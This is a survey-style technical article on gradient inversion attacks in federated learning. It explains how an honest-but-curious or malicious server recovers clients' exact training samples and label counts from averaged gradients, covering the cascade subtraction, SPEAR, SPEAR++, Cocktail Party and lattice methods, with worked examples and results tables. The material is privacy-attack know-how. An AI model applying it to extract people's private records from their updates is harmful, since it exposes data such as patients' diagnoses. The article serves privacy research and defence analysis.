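Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi prove that the wrong label fits a real sample with probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution. They argue that mixtures fail the test too, but don't give a similar proof. They ran their experiments in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes an exact match easy to recognise. In 32-bit training, rounding errors would make the match less exact and would build up with each subtraction. Diana and colleagues, whose attack also subtracts samples, failed to recover 1.5% of a 512-image batch in 32-bit arithmetic, and they attribute this to such errors.

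The test matters most for tables, because a false row of numbers can look like any other record, while a badly reconstructed photograph usually looks wrong. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an earlier attack correctly recovered nearly 1,000 of 2,048 income records, along with about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't distinguish from the real ones.

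### The same procedure in error-correcting codes

Engineers already used this kind of step-by-step subtraction to recover data lost in transmission. *LT Codes* (Luby, 2002) introduced the Luby transform code, in which the sender divides a file into blocks and transmits packets that each combine a few randomly chosen blocks by exclusive-or, a bitwise operation that undoes itself when repeated. A packet with only one block reveals that block. The receiver removes the block from every other packet containing it, which may leave some of those with only one block, and continues. With high probability, slightly more packets than blocks are enough to rebuild the file.

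Samples correspond to blocks and neurons to packets, and the weighted sum at a neuron replaces the exclusive-or. But Luby's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it depends on the sender choosing the blocks for each packet uniformly at random. Whether a sample activates a neuron depends on which side of the neuron's hyperplane it lies, so similar samples tend to activate the same neurons.

The sender also controls how many blocks go into each packet. In the idealised version of Luby's scheme for 100 blocks, 1% of packets contain one block, half contain two and a sixth contain three. In a randomly initialised layer, far too many neurons respond to dozens of samples. An honest-but-curious server can't change this, but a server that alters the biases to imitate Luby's proportions can recover over 90% of batches of several hundred samples on many datasets.

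### What an honest-but-curious server recovers

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU neurons, random Gaussian weights and zero biases. The client returned one FedSGD gradient. The table gives the average percentage of the batch that an honest-but-curious server recovered. HARUS is the only non-image dataset here.

| Dataset | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 | B = 400 |
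|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 24.7 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9 | 88.1 | 26.8 | 11.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 72.2 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| HARUS | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 67.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

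The recovered samples were exact, and all their labels were correct. For six of the eight datasets, averaging over 64 samples gave almost no protection against a server that had altered nothing. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, the best earlier attack of this kind, SPEAR++, handled at most about 65 samples with a layer of the same width.

Most of the gain comes from subtraction. Isolation alone recovered only about a fifth of the ImageNet samples from batches of 100. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) reports 25% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for MNIST with the same layer width and weight distribution. The cascade recovered 95% of the ImageNet samples from batches of 128. On HARUS, it recovered every record in a batch of 64, where Diana and colleagues had isolated only 24% in one round, even with altered weights.

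Once a batch is large enough, adding samples reduces the number the server can recover as well as the share. On ImageNet, the server recovered about 121 images from a batch of 128, but only 45 from a batch of 256 and 27 from a batch of 400. The batch size at which the number starts to fall depends on the data, so a batch of 128 would expose nearly all of a client's ImageNet photographs but only about two of its MNIST digits.

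The handwriting datasets are better protected because they give the attack fewer starting points. Boenisch and colleagues found that 0.6% of the active neurons were exclusive on MNIST, compared with 4.4% on ImageNet and 5.8% on CIFAR-10. This is probably because digits on a black background have less brightness in common than photographs do, so fewer neurons are inactive for almost the whole batch.

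These results apply most directly to the first round of training, because the first-layer weights in these tests were random. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi nevertheless describe their passive attacker as observing "an honestly trained network". Training does not necessarily remove the isolated samples from which the cascade starts. Boenisch and colleagues found that the share of samples they could isolate rose from 5% to 15% over ten epochs on MNIST and fell from 23% to just under 20% over five epochs on CIFAR-10. These figures don't establish whether the cascade would go as far in a trained network, because that also depends on how the remaining samples overlap.

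### Why the cascade stalls

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi followed the cascade through their batch of 256 in which 17 samples had exclusive neurons. The first pass removed those 17, and the next four removed 18, 13, 10 and 3. The process then stopped at 61 samples, or 24% of the batch, because every neuron still active for any of the remaining 195 was active for at least two of them.

The cascade keeps going only if each removal isolates, on average, at least one new sample. Here the first 17 removals isolated 18 more samples, but removing those 18 isolated only 13, and the numbers kept shrinking. In a smaller batch, fewer samples share each neuron, so a removal is more likely to isolate one, and the process can speed up. This helps explain why recovery drops so steeply between batch sizes of 128 and 256. An average such as the 67% on CIFAR-10 could therefore combine batches that the server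 recovered almost completely with others where it stalled early.

The order in which the server recovers samples depends on how selective the neurons are. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi score a sample's atypicality by adding up $1/q_j$ over the neurons it activates, where $q_j$ is the share of the batch that activates neuron j. In a batch of 256, a neuron that only this sample activates adds 256 to the score, while one that half the batch activates adds 2. The vast majority of the 61 recovered samples had high scores. Typical samples mostly activate neurons that many others activate too, so the server recovers them late or not at all.

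This result is partly built into the score, which is high for exactly the samples that activate rare neurons. The visible difference between the images is evidence that depends less on the score, but darkness alone can't be the cause. With zero biases, dimming an image by a constant factor scales every neuron's input without changing its sign, so the dimmed copy activates the same neurons. The exposed images must also differ from the rest in their pattern of light and dark.

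Other attacks also expose some samples more than others. *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (2023) reports that when an attacker used gradient matching to reconstruct MNIST digits from noisy gradients, exposure varied widely between samples and between classes. Privacy seemed reasonable judging by the average error, but many digits were more exposed than the average.

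A client might try to protect itself by leaving out its most unusual records. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea against membership inference, an attack on the finished model that guesses whether a given example was in the training data. They removed the 5,000 most exposed of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and retrained. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the attack originally detected 1.5% of the training images. After the removal, it should have detected only 0.1% of the remaining images, but it detected 0.6% because images that had been safe were now outliers.

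Something similar would happen with the batch of 256, even without retraining. If the client had left out the 17 samples with exclusive neurons, the 18 samples from the second pass would have had exclusive neurons instead. To stop this attack, the client would have to leave out all 61. It would also have to check again in every round, because new weights change which samples are exposed.

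## Separating a whole batch by the rank and sparsity of its gradient

A server whose cascade has stalled can go further, or skip the cascade altogether, by analysing the mixtures from all m neurons together.

Let Δ be the m by B matrix whose columns hold the samples' error signals in the first layer, and let X be the B by d matrix whose rows are the samples. The layer's averaged weight gradient is then

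$$G_0 = \frac{1}{B}\,\Delta X.$$

The rank of $G_0$ is at most B, as in the earlier count of equations and unknowns. It equals B if no sample is a weighted sum of the others and the same is true of the columns of error signals, which requires d and m to be at least B. The server can then find the batch size by computing the rank.

Batches of photographs normally meet the condition on the samples. A batch fails it if it contains the same record twice or holds 50 records from a table with 20 columns. The condition on the error signals can fail too. When Bouros and Liavas trained a fully connected network on the small photographs of Tiny-ImageNet, at most ten neurons in its second layer were active, so the rank there couldn't exceed ten, however large the batch.

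### One unknown matrix

A standard procedure, the singular value decomposition, splits $G_0$ into two factors with the same shapes as Δ and X. Call them L (m by B) and R (B by d). They are almost certainly not the true factors, because for any invertible B by B matrix M, the factors LM and $M^{-1}R$ have the same product. But *SPEAR* proves that, when the rank is B, exactly one invertible matrix Q converts the computed factors into the true ones:

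$$\frac{1}{B}\,\Delta = LQ, \qquad X = Q^{-1}R.$$

This works because the columns of L and the columns of Δ span the same B-dimensional space, so each column of Δ/B is a linear combination of the columns of L. Q contains the coefficients.

A server that finds Q has recovered the whole batch. Q has only $B^2$ entries, however large the inputs are. For 20 CIFAR-10 images, the server must find 400 numbers instead of 61,440 pixel values.

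The weight gradient alone can't determine Q, since every invertible matrix gives a batch and error signals that fit $G_0$ perfectly. The same ambiguity appeared in the two-sample example, where (1, 2) and (3, 0) fitted as well as the real samples. The server needs another fact about the error signals or the samples, and the attacks below differ mainly in which fact they use.

### Finding a sample through the neurons it leaves inactive

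The *SPEAR* attack uses the zeros that the ReLU puts into the error signals. If $q_i$ is the i-th column of Q, then $Lq_i$ lists sample i's error signals, each divided by B. In a freshly initialised network, about half of these entries are zero.

Suppose the server picks B − 1 neurons that sample i leaves inactive. The rows of L for those neurons all give zero when multiplied by $q_i$. This gives B − 1 linear equations for the B entries of $q_i$, and if the equations are independent, they determine $q_i$ up to scale. The server doesn't know which neurons sample i leaves inactive, so it draws B − 1 neurons at random, calculates the direction that gives zero when multiplied by each of their rows (the kernel of those rows), and checks whether it also gives zero for many other neurons' rows.

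A batch of three is the smallest that shows how this method differs from looking for exclusive neurons. The samples could be (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), with nine neurons that each respond to exactly two of them. Neurons 1 to 3 are inactive for the first sample, 4 to 6 for the second and 7 to 9 for the third. No neuron is exclusive, so the cascade can't start. Because there are three samples of three values each, the gradient already has only B columns, so the server can use it directly as L. For larger inputs, the factorisation first reduces each row to B numbers.

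| Neuron | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Times (1, 1, −1) | Times (−1, 3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | (−2, 1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | (−1, 1, −2) | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | (1, 2, −1) | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | (1, 2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | (2, 1, −1) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | (−1, 1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 2 |

If the server draws neurons 1 and 2, the direction that gives zero at both is (1, 1, −1). This direction also gives zero at neuron 3, which the server didn't use, and that is the evidence that it belongs to a real sample. If the server draws neurons 1 and 4, which have no inactive sample in common, the direction is (−1, 3, −1), which gives zero only at those two neurons.

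The difference is much clearer in a realistic layer. With 400 neurons and a batch of 20, a correct direction gives about 200 zeros, while a typical wrong one gives little more than the 19 that the calculation always produces. SPEAR can therefore reject any direction that gives zeros at fewer than 39.5% of the neurons, and it will discard a correct one less than once in 100,000 times.

Some wrong directions still pass the filter, so the server usually has more than B candidates. It starts with the B independent candidates that give the most zeros and calculates the batch and error signals they imply. It runs that batch through its own copy of the layer and counts how often a neuron's activity agrees with the zeros in the error signals. It swaps candidates as long as the agreement improves. The server stops when the agreement is perfect, as it normally is for the true batch, and can confirm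 the result by calculating the gradient of the reconstructed batch.

To calculate the implied batch, the server also needs the scale of each direction, which it gets from the bias gradients. A neuron's bias gradient is the sum of the samples' error signals at that neuron, divided by B. In the example, the other two directions are (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). The three directions give 0, 2 and 2 at neuron 1, and 0, 4 and −2 at neuron 2. If $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the scales of the second and third directions, the bias gradients give the equations $2s_2 + 2s_3 = 2$ and $4s_2 - 2s_3 = 1$, so both scales are ½. The bias gradient at neuron 4 shows that the first direction's scale is also ½. Inverting the scaled matrix then gives exactly the three samples.

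SPEAR doesn't use labels or assumptions about what the data look like. Once the server has a sample and its error signals, it can find the label the same way as in the cascade.

### Why exclusive neurons are unnecessary

An exclusive neuron has to be inactive for B − 1 samples, so such neurons become rarer as the batch grows. SPEAR needs B − 1 neurons that are inactive for one particular sample. The other samples may activate them in almost any pattern, provided the equations stay independent.

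For a batch of 20 and a layer of 200 neurons, the expected number of exclusive neurons is 200 × 20/2²⁰, or about 0.004, if each sample activates each neuron with probability one half. That assumption underestimates the number in real networks, but even if activation rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, there would be only nine or ten exclusive neurons for 20 samples. In contrast, each sample leaves about 100 of the 200 neurons inactive, and the attack needs 19 of them.

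With these settings, *SPEAR* reports exact recovery of 99 out of 100 batches on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. The mean PSNR was between 99 and 126 dB, so the typical pixel was off by about a hundred-thousandth of the brightness range or less. Each batch took under three minutes, even for ImageNet photographs of 720 by 720 pixels. On smaller ImageNet pictures, the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues reached 19.6 dB, even when given the correct labels.

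Gradient matching is harder when all the images in a batch come from the same class, but SPEAR still recovered 98% of such batches of 20 images. Training the network also gave little protection. On MNIST, the attack usually needed fewer draws on a trained network than on an untrained one, though it did slightly worse at some points in training when one of the samples activated unusually many neurons.

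### The cost of guessing

The weakness of SPEAR is the number of guesses. If each sample leaves each neuron inactive with probability one half, a random set of B − 1 neurons is inactive for a given sample with probability $1/2^{B-1}$. To find all B samples, the server needs on average about

$$2^{B-1}\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1B\right)$$

draws, and somewhat more because some sets of equations aren't independent. This comes to about 2 million draws for a batch of 20, 32 million for 24, and 3 × 10³⁰ for 100.

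With a layer of 2,000 neurons, the results matched the theory well, and SPEAR recovered every batch tested, up to a size of about 25. A layer of 200 neurons needed roughly 20 times as many draws. Because the experiments stopped after 2 billion draws, the share of batches recovered with the narrow layer fell from 99% at a batch size of 20 to 63% at 24.

A search can run out of draws even when the gradient contains enough information to reconstruct the batch. Under the same assumption about activations, *SPEAR* proves that an exhaustive search would almost always succeed when the batch is much smaller than the layer. Exhaustive searches on very small networks, with up to 40 neurons and batches of up to ten, agreed with the calculation. Averaging therefore protects batches much smaller than the layer only as long as nobody finds a faster search, and a server can store gradients now and reconstruct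 the samples later if someone finds one.

A server can need fewer guesses if it first runs the attack of Geiping and colleagues, whose blurry images are good enough to predict which neurons each sample leaves inactive. It then draws only from the neurons predicted to be furthest below zero. In a trial with ten Tiny-ImageNet batches per setting, this combination recovered all ten batches of 50 with 400 neurons and six batches of 100 with 2,000 neurons. In the four failures, it still found more than 97 of the 100 directions. But the first stage assumes that the data are smooth images, so the combination is less general than SPEAR alone.

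### Replacing the guesses with a descent

*SPEAR++* (2025) removes the random draws by treating the search for Q as dictionary learning, the signal-processing problem of writing observed data as combinations of a few unknown building blocks. Here the rows of L are the data, the rows of $Q^{-1}$ are the building blocks, and the error signals are the amounts of each block in each row of L.

The server looks for a direction q that makes $Lq$ contain as many zeros as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $Lq$. It can't minimise the number of non-zero entries by small steps, because a small change to q usually leaves that number the same. To compare directions fairly, it first rescales L so that $Lq$ has length 1 whenever q does. Among vectors of equal length, those with many zeros have the smallest sums. For instance, (1, 0) has a sum of 1, while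 (0.71, 0.71) has a sum of 1.41.

The server starts q at a random direction, moves it in steps that reduce the sum, and stops at a local minimum, which is often a column of Q. It repeats this from many starting points and then filters, scales and checks the candidates as SPEAR does. The experiments used a million starting points with 500 steps each, on CIFAR-10 batches and networks with three hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of 100 batches recovered with each of two descent methods, Riemannian Adam and projected gradient descent.

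| m | B | Riemannian Adam | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95 | 25 |
| 200 | 25 | 77 | 0 |
| 200 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7 | 77 |

SPEAR would need around 10⁴⁵ draws for a batch of 150, which is infeasible. The results in *SPEAR++* show that this exponential growth in computation came from SPEAR's search method, not from the averaged gradient. *SPEAR++* also says its results demonstrate that running time grows only polynomially with batch size. They don't quite show that, because every setting used the same number of starting points and the table measures success instead of time.

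At each width, the attack fails above a certain batch size, and this limit grows more slowly than the width. Increasing the width 20-fold, from 200 to 4,000 neurons, raised the largest tested batch with at least 95% success from 20 to 150 samples. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi give a limit of about 65 samples for 1,000 neurons, which is right for reliable recovery, but the attack still recovered 41% of batches of 100 samples at that width.

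Averaging does not necessarily protect batches larger than these limits. With 4,000 neurons and batches of 210, changing only the descent method raised the success rate from 7% to 77%, so most of the failures with Riemannian Adam came from the search. Preliminary experiments suggest that more starting points would close the gap. The cascade also recovers parts of larger batches.

The success rates also slightly overstate how often every image is recovered. *SPEAR++* counts a batch as recovered if its mean PSNR exceeds 90 dB, which can happen even when a few images are bad. In the single Tiny-ImageNet batch that SPEAR failed to recover exactly, two of the 20 directions were wrong and some images were spoiled, but the mean was still 91 dB.

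Besides single averaged gradients, both attacks work on FedAvg updates and on gradients with some added noise. They can also recover the inputs of a fully connected layer deep inside a convolutional network.

### Unmixing without zeros

Both attacks depend on an activation function that produces exact zeros. The leaky ReLU produces none, because it multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. The rank argument still holds, so the server has to find only Q, but it needs evidence other than zeros to do so.

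Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Cocktail Party Attack*, separate the batch using a statistical property of the images. The name refers to a standard signal-processing problem, separating the voices at a party when several microphones each record a different mixture of them. Here, neurons correspond to microphones and samples to voices. The paper adapts a solution called independent component analysis, which uses the fact that the values in a mixture of independent signals tend to follow a bell curve more closely than the values in each signal do. The server therefore searches for combinations of the gradient rows whose pixel values are distributed as differently from a bell curve as possible.

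The search also penalises combinations that are too similar to each other, so that it doesn't keep finding the same image, and it rewards smooth images. The method doesn't determine the sign of each image, so some come out as photographic negatives, and the attacker has to pick the right version by eye. The bias gradients, which fix the scales in SPEAR, could fix the signs as well. The attack needs neither labels nor altered weights, and Kariyappa and colleagues report recognisable images from batches of up to 1,024.

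The recovery is approximate because the assumptions are only approximately true. Photographs are not independent of each other, since many have bright skies at the top or an object in the middle. The assumptions are also specific to images, so the attack is less general than SPEAR, which works equally well on a table of income records.

Bouros and Liavas combine the rank argument with gradient matching. Their attack keeps the dummy images in or near the space that the real samples must occupy, whereas ordinary matching can move them anywhere. In the linear version, this space is the set of all combinations of the gradient's rows. In the affine version, it is the smaller set that the ratios of weight to bias gradients span. The server can force the dummy images to stay in this space (a hard constraint) or penalise their distance from it (a soft one), and it can do the same for the inputs of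 later layers.

The table compares the soft affine version with the Cocktail Party Attack and with matching alone, on fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The scores are LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look. A lower score means the reconstruction looks more like the original, and each score is an average over five batches.

| Data and activation | Attack | B = 16 | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 |
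|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | Matching alone | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| | Cocktail Party | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| | Soft affine | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU | Matching alone | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| | Cocktail Party | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| | Soft affine | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, leaky ReLU | Matching alone | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
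| | Cocktail Party | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| | Soft affine | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU blocks the two exact attacks but makes the soft affine attack much stronger, because every neuron stays active. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ReLU, this attack fails for large batches because at most ten neurons in the second layer are active, which gives too few ratios to describe the space of that layer's inputs.

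The Cocktail Party Attack, which uses only one layer, scores almost the same with either activation. It handles large batches better on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, probably because each Tiny-ImageNet image has four times as many pixels for estimating the shape of the distribution.

Bouros and Liavas also tested what happens when the attacker assumes the wrong batch size. Assuming 12 samples when there were 16 worsened the soft affine score on CIFAR-10 from 0.16 to 0.24, but assuming 32 improved it to 0.03. When the attack reconstructs exactly 16 images, some are duplicates and some of the originals are missing. Reconstructing more images gives the missing ones another chance to appear. The score somewhat overstates the improvement, because the evaluation kept the best 16 of the 32 images by comparing them with the originals, while an attacker would have to choose by eye.

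### Sums of hidden subsets

In *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) approach the same matrix product through cryptography. They assume that every non-zero error signal equals one. Each row of the gradient, multiplied by B, is then the sum of the samples that activate the corresponding neuron, as with neurons 1, 4 and 7 in the table of nine. The server has many such sums but knows neither the samples nor which of them went into each sum. Cryptographers call the task of recovering the samples the hidden subset sum problem.

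The known solutions use lattices, which are grids of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a few vectors. After scaling the pixel values to integers, the server uses the sums to construct a lattice that contains the columns of the activation table. These columns consist only of zeros and ones, which makes them unusually short vectors, and standard algorithms can find short vectors in a lattice. Once the server has the activation table, it can recover the samples by solving linear equations. The reconstructions were exact for batches of ten from CIFAR-10, MNIST and a table of shopping records, and for a batch of 40 cat pictures.

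These results apply only to gradients of the simplified form. Real error signals are positive or negative fractions, not whole numbers, and a list of them is not especially short. Li and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and expect the problem to be much harder without it.

They also calculate that the attack's running time grows roughly as $B^9$, so doubling the batch multiplies the work by about 500. They suggest that this explains why other attacks get worse with larger batches, but a running-time estimate for one family of algorithms can't establish that, because a different algorithm may be faster. *SPEAR++* recovers batches of 150 with real error signals, the case that Li and colleagues expected to be harder. One advantage of the lattice approach is that its oldest version needs only about $2B$ neurons, far fewer per sample than *SPEAR++* used.

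### A guarantee for random weights

None of the attacks so far comes with a proof that an efficient algorithm will succeed on a batch. Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, give one for a network with one hidden layer, a single output and squared loss. The server draws the hidden neurons' weights $w_j$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and sets every output weight to 1/m. The attack uses the gradients of the output weights, which up to a constant factor are

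$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x_i),$$

where σ is the activation function and $r_i$ is the network's prediction for sample i minus its label. In a wide network, $r_i$ hardly depends on any single neuron. The m numbers $g_j$ are then the values of one unknown function of w, measured at m random points that the server knows.

The third derivative of this function contains the samples separately. A result called Stein's lemma says that the server can estimate the average third derivative without differentiating anything, by multiplying each $g_j$ by a fixed cubic expression in $w_j$, written $H_3(w_j)$, and averaging over the neurons:

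$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j\,H_3(w_j) \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{B}\lambda_i\; x_i\otimes x_i\otimes x_i .$$

Each term on the right is a number $\lambda_i$ times the d by d by d array of all products of three entries of $x_i$. Splitting the sum into these terms replaces the search for Q. A matrix can be split into B factors in infinitely many ways, but a three-way array of this form can be split in only one way if the samples are linearly independent. For the ReLU, the third derivative averages to zero, so the server uses the fourth.

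The theorem assumes samples of length 1 and labels of plus or minus one. Let π be the smallest singular value of X, which is 1 when the samples are all at right angles and approaches zero as they become linearly dependent. If B is at most of order $d^{1/4}$ and m is at least of order $d/\pi^4$, then with high probability the server recovers every label, and the reconstructed samples $\hat{x}_i$ satisfy

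$$\sqrt{\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert\hat{x}_i-x_i\rVert^2}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\pi^2}\,\tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\right).$$

The tilde hides logarithms and powers of B, and constants that depend on the activation function are omitted. Recovery is approximate, but widening the layer can make the error as small as desired. Halving the error bound takes four times as many neurons.

These conditions are much stricter than what the other attacks need in practice. For CIFAR-10 images, $d^{1/4}$ is about 7, and the layer must be wider than the 3,072 inputs, while *SPEAR++* recovers batches of 65 with 1,000 neurons. Similar samples require an even wider layer. For two images at an angle of 30 degrees, $\pi^4$ is about 0.018, so the layer must be about 56 times wider than for two at right angles. The main experiments of Wang and colleagues use the easiest case, two synthetic samples at right angles,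 with 5,000 neurons. Networks are also not usually initialised with equal output weights, so a server that follows the training protocol could rely on the theorem only if the protocol prescribed them.

The same analysis identifies networks in which averaging does hide the samples. If the activation function is linear and the network has a single output, both layers' gradients depend on the batch only through the sum $\sum_i r_i x_i$. The first layer's weight gradient then has rank at most one, whatever the batch size, because each sample's error signal is a multiple of the same list of output weights. Any two batches with the same sum produce identical gradients, so the server can't tell them apart however much computing power it has. With a quadratic activation, the server can learn the space that the samples span but in general not the samples themselves. The ReLU and other common activation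 functions don't hide the samples in either of these ways.

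## What the averaged gradient reveals about labels

A server that can't reconstruct any sample in a batch may still be able to infer which classes are present and how often each occurs. It needs only the gradients of the last layer, where each class has its own output. Labels can themselves be sensitive. Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022), in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning*, give the example of hospitals that jointly train a model to diagnose diseases, where a label may reveal a patient's illness.

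The bias of class c adds directly to output c, so a sample's gradient for that bias is the entry $g_{ic}$ of its loss vector. With cross-entropy loss, this is the predicted probability $p_{ic}$, minus 1 if c is the sample's label. Averaging over the batch gives

$$\bar g_c = \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_{ic} = \bar p_c - \frac{n_c}{B},$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the mean probability that the network gives to class c and $n_c$ is the number of samples with that label. The gradient is therefore the mean predicted probability minus the class's share of the batch. Averaging blends inputs into mixtures, but it only adds up the labels, and a sum of labels is a count.

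Suppose a network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, and a batch has four samples with labels 3, 3, 5 and 7. The averaged gradient is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for class 3, 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 for classes 5 and 7, and +0.1 for the other seven. The negative values show which classes are present. Each occurrence lowers the gradient by 1/4, so class 3 must occur twice and classes 5 and 7 once each.

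The signs are less reliable in larger batches. If B = 40 and a class appears three times, its gradient is 0.1 − 0.075 = +0.025. A server that looks only for negative values would miss this class, and with uniform predictions it would miss every class with B/K = 4 samples or fewer. The server can still recover the count, because each occurrence lowers the gradient by 0.025, and +0.025 is three such steps below 0.1.

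To count the steps, the server needs their starting point, $\bar p_c$. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) derives the counts from the bias gradients and the network's outputs, and identifies the outputs as the difficult part to obtain, because the server has the model but not the inputs. The server can therefore only estimate $\bar p_c$, and an error of e shifts the count by Be. Since counts are whole numbers, rounding corrects any error below 1/(2B), which is 0.125 for a batch of four but only 0.0125 for a batch of 40.

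### Finding which classes are present

For a single sample, *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) extracts the label with 100% accuracy by finding the only negative entry in the loss vector, which belongs to the correct class. This works however well the network is trained, because the correct class never gets a probability of exactly 1. It also works without biases, because the weight gradients for class c are $g_{ic}$ times the outputs of the last hidden layer. A ReLU or sigmoid keeps those outputs from being negative, so the weight gradients have the same sign as $g_{ic}$.

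In a batch, a negative weight gradient for class c still means that the class is present, because samples with other labels contribute only positive amounts or zero. But a class can be present without having a negative gradient, as in the batch of 40. When Wainakh and colleagues tested an untrained network on handwritten digits in batches of 2 to 128, about 18% of the gradients were positive although the class was present.

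Yin and colleagues improved on this with GradInversion, their attack for reconstructing images from convolutional networks. Adding up all the weight gradients for a class can hide a negative one among many positive ones, so they take the lowest gradient for each class instead and pick the B classes with the lowest values. One neuron in the last hidden layer that responds mainly to one sample is enough to produce a low value for that sample's class. The table gives the percentage of labels recovered from batches of ImageNet training images (1,000 classes) without repeated labels.

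| B | Sum of the gradients | Smallest gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 95.9 | 99.6 |
| 32 | 89.9 | 99.3 |
| 64 | 84.5 | 98.8 |
| 96 | 80.5 | 97.9 |

The rule always returns B different classes, so it can't be entirely right if a label repeats. Yin and colleagues are too optimistic in saying that labels generally don't repeat when the batch is much smaller than the number of classes. If all 1,000 classes are equally likely, about 40% of random batches of 32 contain a repeat, as do 99% of batches of 96. Repeats alone cause few errors, though, because a batch of 96 has about 92 different labels on average, which would allow an accuracy of up to 95%. With ten classes, the rule is useless for any batch of ten or more, because it would return every class.

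Dang and colleagues took a different approach in *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* (2021). For each neuron in the last hidden layer, the gradients of its outgoing weights form a list of K numbers that is a weighted sum of the samples' loss vectors. If the layer has at least B neurons, these lists normally span the same space as the loss vectors. The server can compute this space by singular value decomposition and check, for each class, whether the space contains a vector that is negative only at that class. If the class is present, the space does contain one, because the loss vector of any sample in that class is negative only there. The weights in the sums can have any sign, so the method also works with activation functions that produce negative values.

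This method identifies which labels are in the batch but not how many times each appears, and it needs the batch size B to be smaller than the number of classes K. As B approaches K, the space becomes so large that absent classes also pass the test. In the earlier three-class example, the loss vectors were (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4, −0.8). Adding them and reversing the signs gives (−0.6, 0.1, 0.5), which is negative only at class 1, so class 1 passes the test even though neither sample had that label.

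Attackers still rely on the simple sign rule. According to *CENSOR* (2025), a paper on defences, several image attacks start by inferring the label this way. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) uses the signs of summed last-layer gradients when a language model is tuned for classification, and describes tasks with two classes as less ambiguous. That is true for a single sample, but not for a batch that contains both classes. With two classes, the two entries of every loss vector are equal and opposite, so their sums over the batch are too, and at most one sum can be negative. An attacker using the sign rule therefore finds only one class even when both are present.

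### Counting repeated labels

Wainakh and colleagues recover label counts with an attack called Label Leakage from Gradients (LLG). The server adds up the weight gradients for each class and assumes that every occurrence of a label lowers its class's sum by the same fixed amount. It first lists each class with a negative sum once and adds that amount back to the class's sum. It then repeatedly lists the class with the lowest remaining sum and adds the amount back again, until the list has B labels, so it has to know or guess the batch size B.

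The step is exactly 1/B for bias gradients, but for weight gradients it depends on the activations, so the server must estimate it. If the server has only the gradients, it adds up the negative ones, divides by B and multiplies by 1 + 1/K. Wainakh and colleagues chose this correction by experiment. For the batch with labels 3, 3, 5 and 7, applying the formula to the bias gradients gives −0.7/4 × 1.1, or about −0.19, whereas the true step is −0.25. The server lists classes 3, 5 and 7 and subtracts the estimated step from each, which leaves −0.21, +0.04 and +0.04. One label is still missing, and class 3 has the lowest value, so the server correctly lists class 3 again.

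A server that also uses the model can estimate both the step and the offset (the part of the gradient that comes from $\bar p_c$) by computing gradients for dummy images with known labels. Real images of the same classes give better estimates. With ten batches of such images per class, the attack got more than 98% of the labels right on untrained networks, for batches of up to 128 images and tasks with 5, 10 or 100 classes. Half of each attacked batch came from one class and a quarter from another, so repeated labels were common.

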